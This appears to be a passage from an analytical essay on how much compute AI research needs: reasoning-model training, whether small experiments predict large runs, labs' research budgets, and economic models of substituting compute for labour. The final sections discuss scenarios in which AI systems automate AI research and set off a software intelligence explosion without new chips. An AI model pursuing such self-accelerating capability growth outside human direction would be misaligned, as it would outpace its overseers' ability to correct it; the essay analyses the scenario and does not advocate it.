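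DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence that some important methods take a lot of compute to invent. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, while the final run for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on H100s. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to three methods: compressing the model's working memory, a mixture-of-experts design, and calculating with less precise numbers. In Barnett's catalogue, the papers behind these methods each used between 1.1 and 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which puts them well inside the half that used the most compute. Even so, the largest of the three used only as much compute as about 50 H100s running for ninety days, or roughly 4% of the chip time in DeepSeek-V3's final run. A mid-sized company could easily afford that, but most university groups could not.

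### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that the field once again needed ideas more than chips. In the 1990s, he said, compute was the bottleneck because researchers had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. He said today's computers are large enough that it is no longer obvious that proving an idea takes much more compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of the time, which he put at about two of today's. He thought one could argue that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was not especially heavy on compute either. He accepted that building the best possible system takes a great deal of compute.

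The history is accurate but incomplete. By Barnett's figures, even 64 of the Transformer team's chips together would have been slower than a single H100. But Patel pointed out that the Transformer became the standard because people kept testing it with more and more compute, and asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history and answered that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to convince itself and others. He has an obvious interest in this being true, since the company has raised $3 billion and its rivals have far more. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing gains but that something important would still be missing.

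Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes the opposite view. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have more compute than almost anyone. Epoch AI argues that if ideas were the only bottleneck, smaller groups should have produced more of these breakthroughs. It concedes in a note that the inventors may not have needed much compute, but still finds it significant that they worked at these companies.

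Companies produced 29 of Barnett's 36 methods, but this is only limited evidence that inventing a method takes large compute, because rich companies also hire many of the best researchers. Several of the 29 would have run on one machine. Google trained the Transformer on eight GPUs, for example, which other organisations could also have afforded. Reasoning models are a better test because inventing them may have taken much more computing.

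### How much compute went into reasoning models?

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. Developers train it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

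OpenAI was the first to announce a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It has not published how much compute the work took, but its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the reinforcement learning as "large-scale" and reported that o1 kept improving with more of it. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic matched it within a few months. Epoch AI has heard secondhand that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If these accounts are right, finding an approach that worked was the hard part, and a company that can pay for years of attempts has an advantage even when the successful attempt costs little.

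DeepSeek has published more about its own version. Its researchers first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and the results gave them the confidence to scale up. They then trained R1-Zero, a model with 660 billion parameters, for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining the underlying model. Eight H800s would still have needed nearly a year and a half to do it. DeepSeek was also following OpenAI, so it already knew that something like this could work.

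Later models used much more compute. Khatri and colleagues say that compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and by a similar amount between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Their own study, done largely at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on chips newer and faster than the H100. By comparison, the most compute-intensive entry in Barnett's catalogue comes to about 270,000 GPU-hours on H100s.

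Nearly all of that compute went into comparing existing methods. Khatri and colleagues tested one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then retested the stable ones in runs of up to 16,000. One of the most useful changes was to use more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate at maths problems from 52% to 61%. Another company, MiniMax, had already published the idea, which takes very little effort to try, but measuring how much it helped took a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues complain that progress in reinforcement learning depends on experiments so large that they exclude most academics, and they hope their formula for predicting long runs from shorter ones will help.

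Barnett thought that inventing post-training methods might take less compute than inventing pretraining methods, because post-training used less, but warned that this might not last. The small projects of 2026 differ widely in how much compute they used for reinforcement learning. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took 1,697 GPU-hours, five times as much as all the other training stages together. Most of that time went into generating answers, and some chips sat idle while others finished answers of up to 16,384 tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), about a model for Indian languages, lists only 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples. Those figures cover only the released model, not tests or discarded runs. Both projects mainly applied known methods, so their figures measure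 the compute needed to use reinforcement learning methods rather than to invent them.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that much of this computing is unnecessary. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the most likely next token differed at only 1–4% of positions, usually where the original model was uncertain. The trained model's top choice was almost always among the original model's top five. When they substituted the trained model's choices at just those positions, the original model solved as many maths problems as the trained one. Random substitutions at the same positions did not help.

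They then built a cheaper training method on this finding. The original model attempts each of a small set of problems several times, and the researchers keep those it gets right only some of the time. Training then adjusts the model only where it was unsure, towards the choices that led to correct answers. After a few minutes on one GPU, this method matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six maths tests, at about a thousandth of the cost.

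Akgül and colleagues' method finishes in minutes with a thousandfold saving in compute, which implies that the runs they matched took hundreds or perhaps a few thousand GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues begin fitting their curves only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, and their longest run kept improving up to 100,000. Akgül and colleagues have therefore shown a substitute for small amounts of reinforcement learning in mathematics that needs little compute, but it falls short of replacing what the leading companies do. They also could not have discovered the pattern without models that other people had already trained with reinforcement learning.

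Post-training research that uses little hardware of its own often depends on someone else's compute. *LeAct* ran its experiments on modest hardware, but used Anthropic's Claude models to write the initial examples of reasoning for the largest of its games. The paper's GPU-hours exclude that work, which ran in a data centre elsewhere.

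## Do findings from small experiments hold at large scale?

About half of the methods in Barnett's survey would have been possible on eight H100s. A developer who reads about one of them still has to decide whether to use it in a training run that occupies a data centre for months, and small experiments can mislead in either direction. A method can beat its rival at 10^19 FLOP, which takes about seven hours on one H100, but lose to it at 10^25, or it can look useless at 10^19 but save most of the compute at 10^25.

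### When two curves cross

Each method has its own scaling law, and its loss can never fall below a certain floor, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers often write the part above the floor as:

**loss above the floor = A × compute^(−a)**

A sets the height of the curve and a sets how steeply it falls. Suppose an old method has A = 20 and a = 0.05, while a new one has A = 50 and a = 0.07. (These numbers are invented, but real curves look similar.)

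| Compute for the old method | Loss above floor, old | Loss above floor, new | Compute the new method needs to match the old | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.24 | 2.34 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.55 |
| 10^22 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 29 |

The curves cross where compute^0.02 equals 50/20, at about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. A researcher who stopped at 10^19 FLOP would find the new method slightly worse and probably drop it. If the curves' labels were swapped, the new method would look good in a small test but waste money in a large run.

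The last column shows the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute used to train a model with the old method divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. In the bottom row, this is 10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^23), or 29. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse. With these two curves, every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale and one small test could measure it.

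Some published gains come from single comparisons. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while the smaller 2017 Transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. For RoPE, a method of encoding word order, the paper compares two language models, with 110 million and 65 million parameters, that performed similarly after the same number of training steps, and so estimates a 1.7-fold gain. That estimate also includes the effect of any other difference between the two models.

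### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whole curves instead. It comes from the MIT group that produced the 91% figure for scale-dependent methods cited earlier. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain why they could not find a gain anywhere near that large in small models.

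The researchers took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, a kind of test called an ablation. No single component mattered much. The modern way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44 over the original, and a newer formula inside each unit improved it by a factor of 1.17. Different schedules for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) changed efficiency by less than 5%. Combined gains were smaller than the separate ones implied. Multiplying the separate gains of four modern components predicted a factor of 3.4, but together they gave only 1.3. This may be because an old component harms a modern model more than it harmed the design it came from. Even after adding published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data, the researchers reached a total gain of only 76 times.

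They found the missing progress by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that most language models used before it. They trained both at a range of sizes up to 20 or 30 million parameters and fitted a curve to each:

- LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

These curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a fraction of a second. The Transformer was therefore ahead at every size tested, and its lead grew with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports a gain of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 28 at 10^17, based on an earlier version of the results.

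The other scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, which replaced the rule Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from this change. The formula gives a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, which is easy to miss, and about 46 at 10^25 FLOP.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a large run in 2023, the paper estimates efficiency gains of 352-fold from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from all the changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, although the abstract gives 6,930. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums. For someone training models with 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only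 about 20-fold, less than chips improved over a decade.

The percentages depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, and the largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so they extended their curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large Transformers. The most reliable part of the result is that the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain, which held in every variation they tried.

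Scale dependence also makes it harder to tell how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who builds the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with more compute. The gain rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at twofold against an ordinary Transformer, which would mean no progress. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from running an old idea with more compute, a possibility that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises.

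Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the MIT group may have underestimated scale dependence by treating the gain from mixture of experts as 2 at every scale. It cites one paper that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20. In both papers, the gain rises with compute. Because the two estimates are far apart, the rise is more believable than the size of the gain.

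Other gains shrink at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering poor text out of the training data helps small models but eventually hurts as compute grows. This could affect the findings of Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), which compared public model designs and public data from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, and better model designs gave only 3.7. Patel warns that this ranking might not hold for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Many changes to model design are also meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, and are of little use in small ones.

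### Were the big advances visible in small runs?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. Josephson reaches a similar conclusion in the essay discussed earlier. For the paper behind that essay, Sanderson and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one method at a time.

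| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, RoPE and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first two methods as compute-dependent because they harmed the smaller model but hardly harmed the larger one. (Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones.) They class the others as compute-independent because they helped at both sizes. But the combined gain from these other methods roughly halved between the smaller model and the larger one. If it kept falling like that, it would disappear long before models reached the size of a leading one, though two sizes so close together can't show whether the fall would continue.

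Critics on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that three of the study's main examples started small. The original papers on the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention used runs of only about 10^19 FLOP, and the inventors had probably noticed each method's benefit in runs 5 to 100 times smaller. Sanderson and colleagues concede that researchers may often first discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

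At least some of the most valuable methods showed their benefits in small experiments. It is much harder to know how many others did not. A method that does harm below 10^22 FLOP and helps above it would have failed every small test, so there would be no paper about it. Very large advances like the Transformer are also the easiest to notice, so they are weak evidence about the ordinary improvements that make up most research.

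More importantly, the critics argued that a gain can be predictable without being constant. If it grows steadily with scale, a researcher can measure it at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

### Making small runs stand in for large ones

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, set out a standard procedure for testing whether a new model design's advantage holds at larger scale. They say that academic papers often compare two designs at a single small size, which can't show whether their ranking will reverse at larger sizes. In their procedure, researchers train the old and new designs at five compute levels, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, then fit a curve to each design's results and compare the curves. If the new design passes, they use it in a billion-parameter model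 trained on about 150 billion tokens to see whether the advantage remains.

One run at each of the five steps takes a total of 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP, or about four days on one H100. This minimal version reuses the old design's settings, which is fair only if the two designs are very similar. A thorough version tries four to six model sizes at every step and, for example, 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size. With five sizes, testing a single new design this way takes 80 times as much compute, or about eleven months on one H100.

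Wang and colleagues' fitted curves match the measured losses of their two baseline designs to within about 0.3% on average. On Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer curve at 10^20 FLOP, a 0.25% change in loss corresponds to about a 7% change in compute. A twofold gain would be clear despite errors of this size, but an improvement of a few per cent could go undetected, and leading developers accumulate many improvements that small.

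All of these comparisons require good settings. A better method can lose to a worse one if its learning rate is wrong, and searching for the right rate in a very large model takes too much compute. Researchers therefore tune a small model and carry its settings over. But in an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes with width (the number of units in each layer), because each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so the same adjustment to each parameter has a bigger effect. Maximal update parametrization (μP) cancels this out by rescaling the starting values and learning rates of different layers, so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is close to the best for a wide one.

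According to the theory behind μP, the best settings stop changing as a network's width approaches infinity. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't establish how soon this happens, though in practice it seems to happen quickly. *μpscaling small models* (2026) carried settings over to a network ten times as wide and says that much bigger jumps work if the small network has at least about 100 units per layer. The full μP scheme may not be necessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that settings transfer nearly as well between ordinary networks after a single change to the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

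Findings from small experiments transfer less reliably to longer training runs than to wider models. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings for a short run must be adjusted for a long one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer through μP works mainly early in training, unless developers also change weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. Leading models train for months, so small runs differ from them most in training length.

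### How often do small runs pick the winner?

The largest public test concerns training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For about 80% of all pairs of collections, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The smaller models needed only about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter models.

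Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes, and none predicted better for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. The choice of measurement made more difference. On several standard benchmarks, researchers could get above 80% with 0.01% of the compute by looking at the probability that a small model gave to the right answer instead of counting its right answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) explains that counting is a problem because small models often score no better than chance. Loss on general text isn't a reliable substitute, because it is only weakly related to how well a model does particular tasks.

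An 80% success rate is useful for choosing between two data sets, but the largest of these experiments used only about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Grok 4's training run used nearly a million times more. Nobody has published a test of this kind near frontier scale, since it would require training many frontier-scale models only to compare them.

Rankings can reverse even when a model little more than doubles in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better after seeing the same text 36 times than after 24, but the order reversed at 80 million parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs and finds only modest agreement between small and large models' rankings when the small models use standard learning rates (a rank correlation below 0.75,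 where 1 means identical order). The small models predicted the large models' rankings better when trained with much lower learning rates. Some of the failures therefore come from fixable problems in how researchers run small experiments.

Rankings of optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters in response to its errors, are similarly unstable. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a study of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in which one newer family's advantage shrank as models grew, and the rankings also depended on training length. The survey recommends testing combinations of model size and training length, which again multiplies the compute needed. Some optimisers do rank consistently. In the benchmark *OmniOpt* (2026), an optimiser called SOAP ranked similarly across eight combinations of model design and size, while the better-known Muon did well only with some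 designs.

### Two recent small projects

"Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks" (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory, describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. The model improves its answer to a puzzle by passing it through the same two layers repeatedly. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several large models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

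Large general models have since scored far higher than the tiny model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, measured Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% on the first test and 77% on the second in 2026. Jolicoeur-Martineau used public puzzles and the foundation uses private ones, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too big for that to matter. The tiny model also had to train on examples from the puzzles it would face, and it can't hold a conversation or write code. Increasing it from two layers to four made it fit its few training examples too closely and do worse on new puzzles. Repeated passes through one small network may still prove useful in large models, but the paper gives no evidence either way.

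Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, tested more directly whether small-scale findings hold in larger models with his 2026 "autoresearch" project. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the edit if the result improves, and repeats. Karpathy reported that after about two days the agent had found around 20 changes that improved a 12-layer model, and that all of them also improved a 24-layer model. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 on a machine with eight GPUs from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

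This is good evidence that an agent with very little hardware can find improvements that carry over to a larger model, at least when that model is only modestly larger. If those GPUs were H100s at 40% utilisation, the final run took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and Grok 4's was about 25 million times as big. Five-minute runs also favour changes that help early in training, which are the most likely to fade in a long run. Only a company with enough chips to train a leading model could find out whether any of the 20 changes would help one.

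## Would research at the leading laboratories slow down with fewer chips?

Research at the leading laboratories would probably slow down with fewer chips, though by less than the cut in chips. These companies spend most of their research compute on experiments and other exploratory work, not on the training runs behind released models. With fewer chips, they would have to test fewer ideas, test them at smaller scales, or choose more carefully what to test. Economists disagree about how much careful choice can replace experiments. Most have instead asked whether a huge increase in AI-supplied research labour could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips.

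### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the other uses as trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

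The totals come from documents that OpenAI prepared for investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but Epoch AI isn't sure what the two categories mean. It assumed that the $1 billion was half of a cost spread over two years, so it doubled that amount and added it to the $3 billion.

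Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the probable number of chips by the length of the run and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The middle of its ranges gives about $400 million, most of the total for all final runs. If every input were at the top of its range, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the research and development budget. The estimate of final runs' share, 10%, could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they almost certainly took a minority of the money. The remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for about eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5, so OpenAI can't have tested many of its ideas at that size.

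Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final training runs from published details of their models, and again found that these runs made up a minority of the spending. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports from December 2025 that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI takes to cover all research compute. The reports also gave a profit margin that implies $2.7 billion for inference.

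| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Final runs as a share of research and development compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not known |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 23% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12% |

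The shares in the last column cover a full year for the Chinese companies, so they don't match the spending periods exactly. MiniMax's share is also uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the whole Hailuo family of models, the share is about 12%. All the shares measure money rather than computing operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting between runs, so their share of computation is probably lower than their share of spending.

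A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it already knows what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

These budgets show that companies consider experiments worth the money, but not that every experiment is essential. A company that lost some chips would presumably drop its least promising experiments first. It could also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so it could in principle have lost a quarter of its chips without cutting research, but it would have given up about half of the capacity that earns its revenue.

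### How easily can researchers replace chips?

Economists often treat research as a production process with two inputs, which here are research compute (K) and research labour (L). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula called the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

**research output = (½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

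Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so each is of limited use without the other. When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of K × L.

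Suppose a laboratory starts with K and L both equal to 1, so its output is also 1, and then increases its labour a hundredfold without adding chips. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2. More labour could never raise it above 2. If σ is 2, then r is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30, and more labour could keep raising it without limit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour, same chips | Output with unlimited labour, same chips | Output with half the chips, same labour | Output with a tenth of the chips, same labour |
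|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 30 | No ceiling | 0.73 | 0.43 |

If a laboratory lost half its research chips, its output would fall by 27% to 33% in every row, so the elasticity would hardly matter. The elasticity matters much more for a tenfold cut, where the loss ranges from 57% to 82%, and most for a very large increase in labour. Economists who disagree completely about whether AI will cause explosive progress on existing chips can therefore still roughly agree on the effect of a modest cut.

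The equal weights are an assumption too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company minimises its costs, the weight on each input equals its share of spending. In the accounts Epoch AI collected, research compute made up about 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and at least 59% at Anthropic. These shares are rough because they include final training runs and staff who do no research. With a weight of 70% on compute, losing half the chips would cut output by about 40%, and at an elasticity of 0.83 the ceiling would fall from 32 to about 6.

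Output in this formula means research effort, which isn't quite the same as progress. Whitfill and Wu allow that doubling effort may less than double progress, since people working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. If so, losing chips would slow progress somewhat less than these figures suggest.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from laboratories' past choices. They collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

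The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that elasticity, halving the price of compute relative to labour goes with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. As compute became cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, as happens when buyers can easily swap one input for another.

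But researchers may need larger experiments as leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of their model, which replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a leading training run. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

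The answers differ because the input's price fell under one definition and rose under the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but leading training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. They were taking advantage of a falling price if the input is compute, but if it is near-frontier experiments, they kept paying as the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments.

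Neither answer deserves much confidence. For the frontier-experiments version, Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, even though the version depends on measuring changes in that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

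The ratio is also doubtful. It apparently comes from the same $1 billion and $3 billion that Epoch AI later added together. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs. An error of this kind would affect the elasticity only if it changed from year to year. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

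The raw-compute version has better data, but its elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero when the size of training runs was taken into account. If this version were correct, the elasticity should not have changed.

### Would experiments hold back a large AI workforce?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and a laboratory had millions of capable researchers but no new chips. The sceptical case, which Davidson attributes to Epoch AI among others, is that any number of researchers would still have to run experiments to find out what works, and would need more of them as the easy discoveries ran out. Epoch AI pointed to an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research were similar, even unlimited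 labour could make progress only about six times faster.

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

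Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at their company became as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times faster. The sample is very small, and the respondents were guessing about a situation none of them had seen. But if they are even roughly right, better researchers could get far more out of the same chips.

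Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute. If better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest runs count, and better methods don't provide more of those. Davidson answers that methods kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could run fell, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips.

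This answer works against the claim that researchers need a fixed number of frontier-sized experiments, but it is weaker against the claim that they need ever larger ones. The compute used in a typical experiment grew enormously during the same decade, and the MIT group's comparison of Transformers with older networks showed that some of the best methods gained their value from that growth. Nobody knows how fast methods would improve if experiments stopped getting bigger.

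Davidson also considers the maximum pace of progress that the manufacturing estimates imply. The range he was told of puts this maximum between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He finds anything below 10 implausible, because a vast number of brilliant researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a shortage of chips would hardly matter until research labour had grown perhaps 100,000-fold. But this conclusion relies on giving compute and research labour equal weights. If compute has a weight of 70%, an elasticity of 0.83 caps progress at six times today's pace, which is below the minimum Davidson finds plausible. He could raise his estimate of the elasticity, but the argument would then depend mostly on his intuition about the maximum pace.

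He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that methods will improve by a factor of 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

Epoch AI still considers experiments a serious constraint. Its 2026 essay on smaller competitors argues that most compute spending goes to experiments because researchers often need a lot of compute to check whether a method still works at larger sizes. The spending figures only partly support this, because the leading companies had plenty of compute in 2024 compared with earlier years, and researchers with plenty of compute may run experiments they could have replaced with more thought.

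A more direct survey would help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would come from the people who decide how to use researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal would be to give research teams random amounts of each, though this would be expensive.

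### Can AI speed up research without more chips?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in people or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Better methods produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and leads to still better methods. The loop accelerates only if each round more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

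They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. From past data, they assume that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both tripled each year, so tripling efficiency takes about three times the effort. Tripling efficiency raises the index score by about 7 points. To keep the loop going, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

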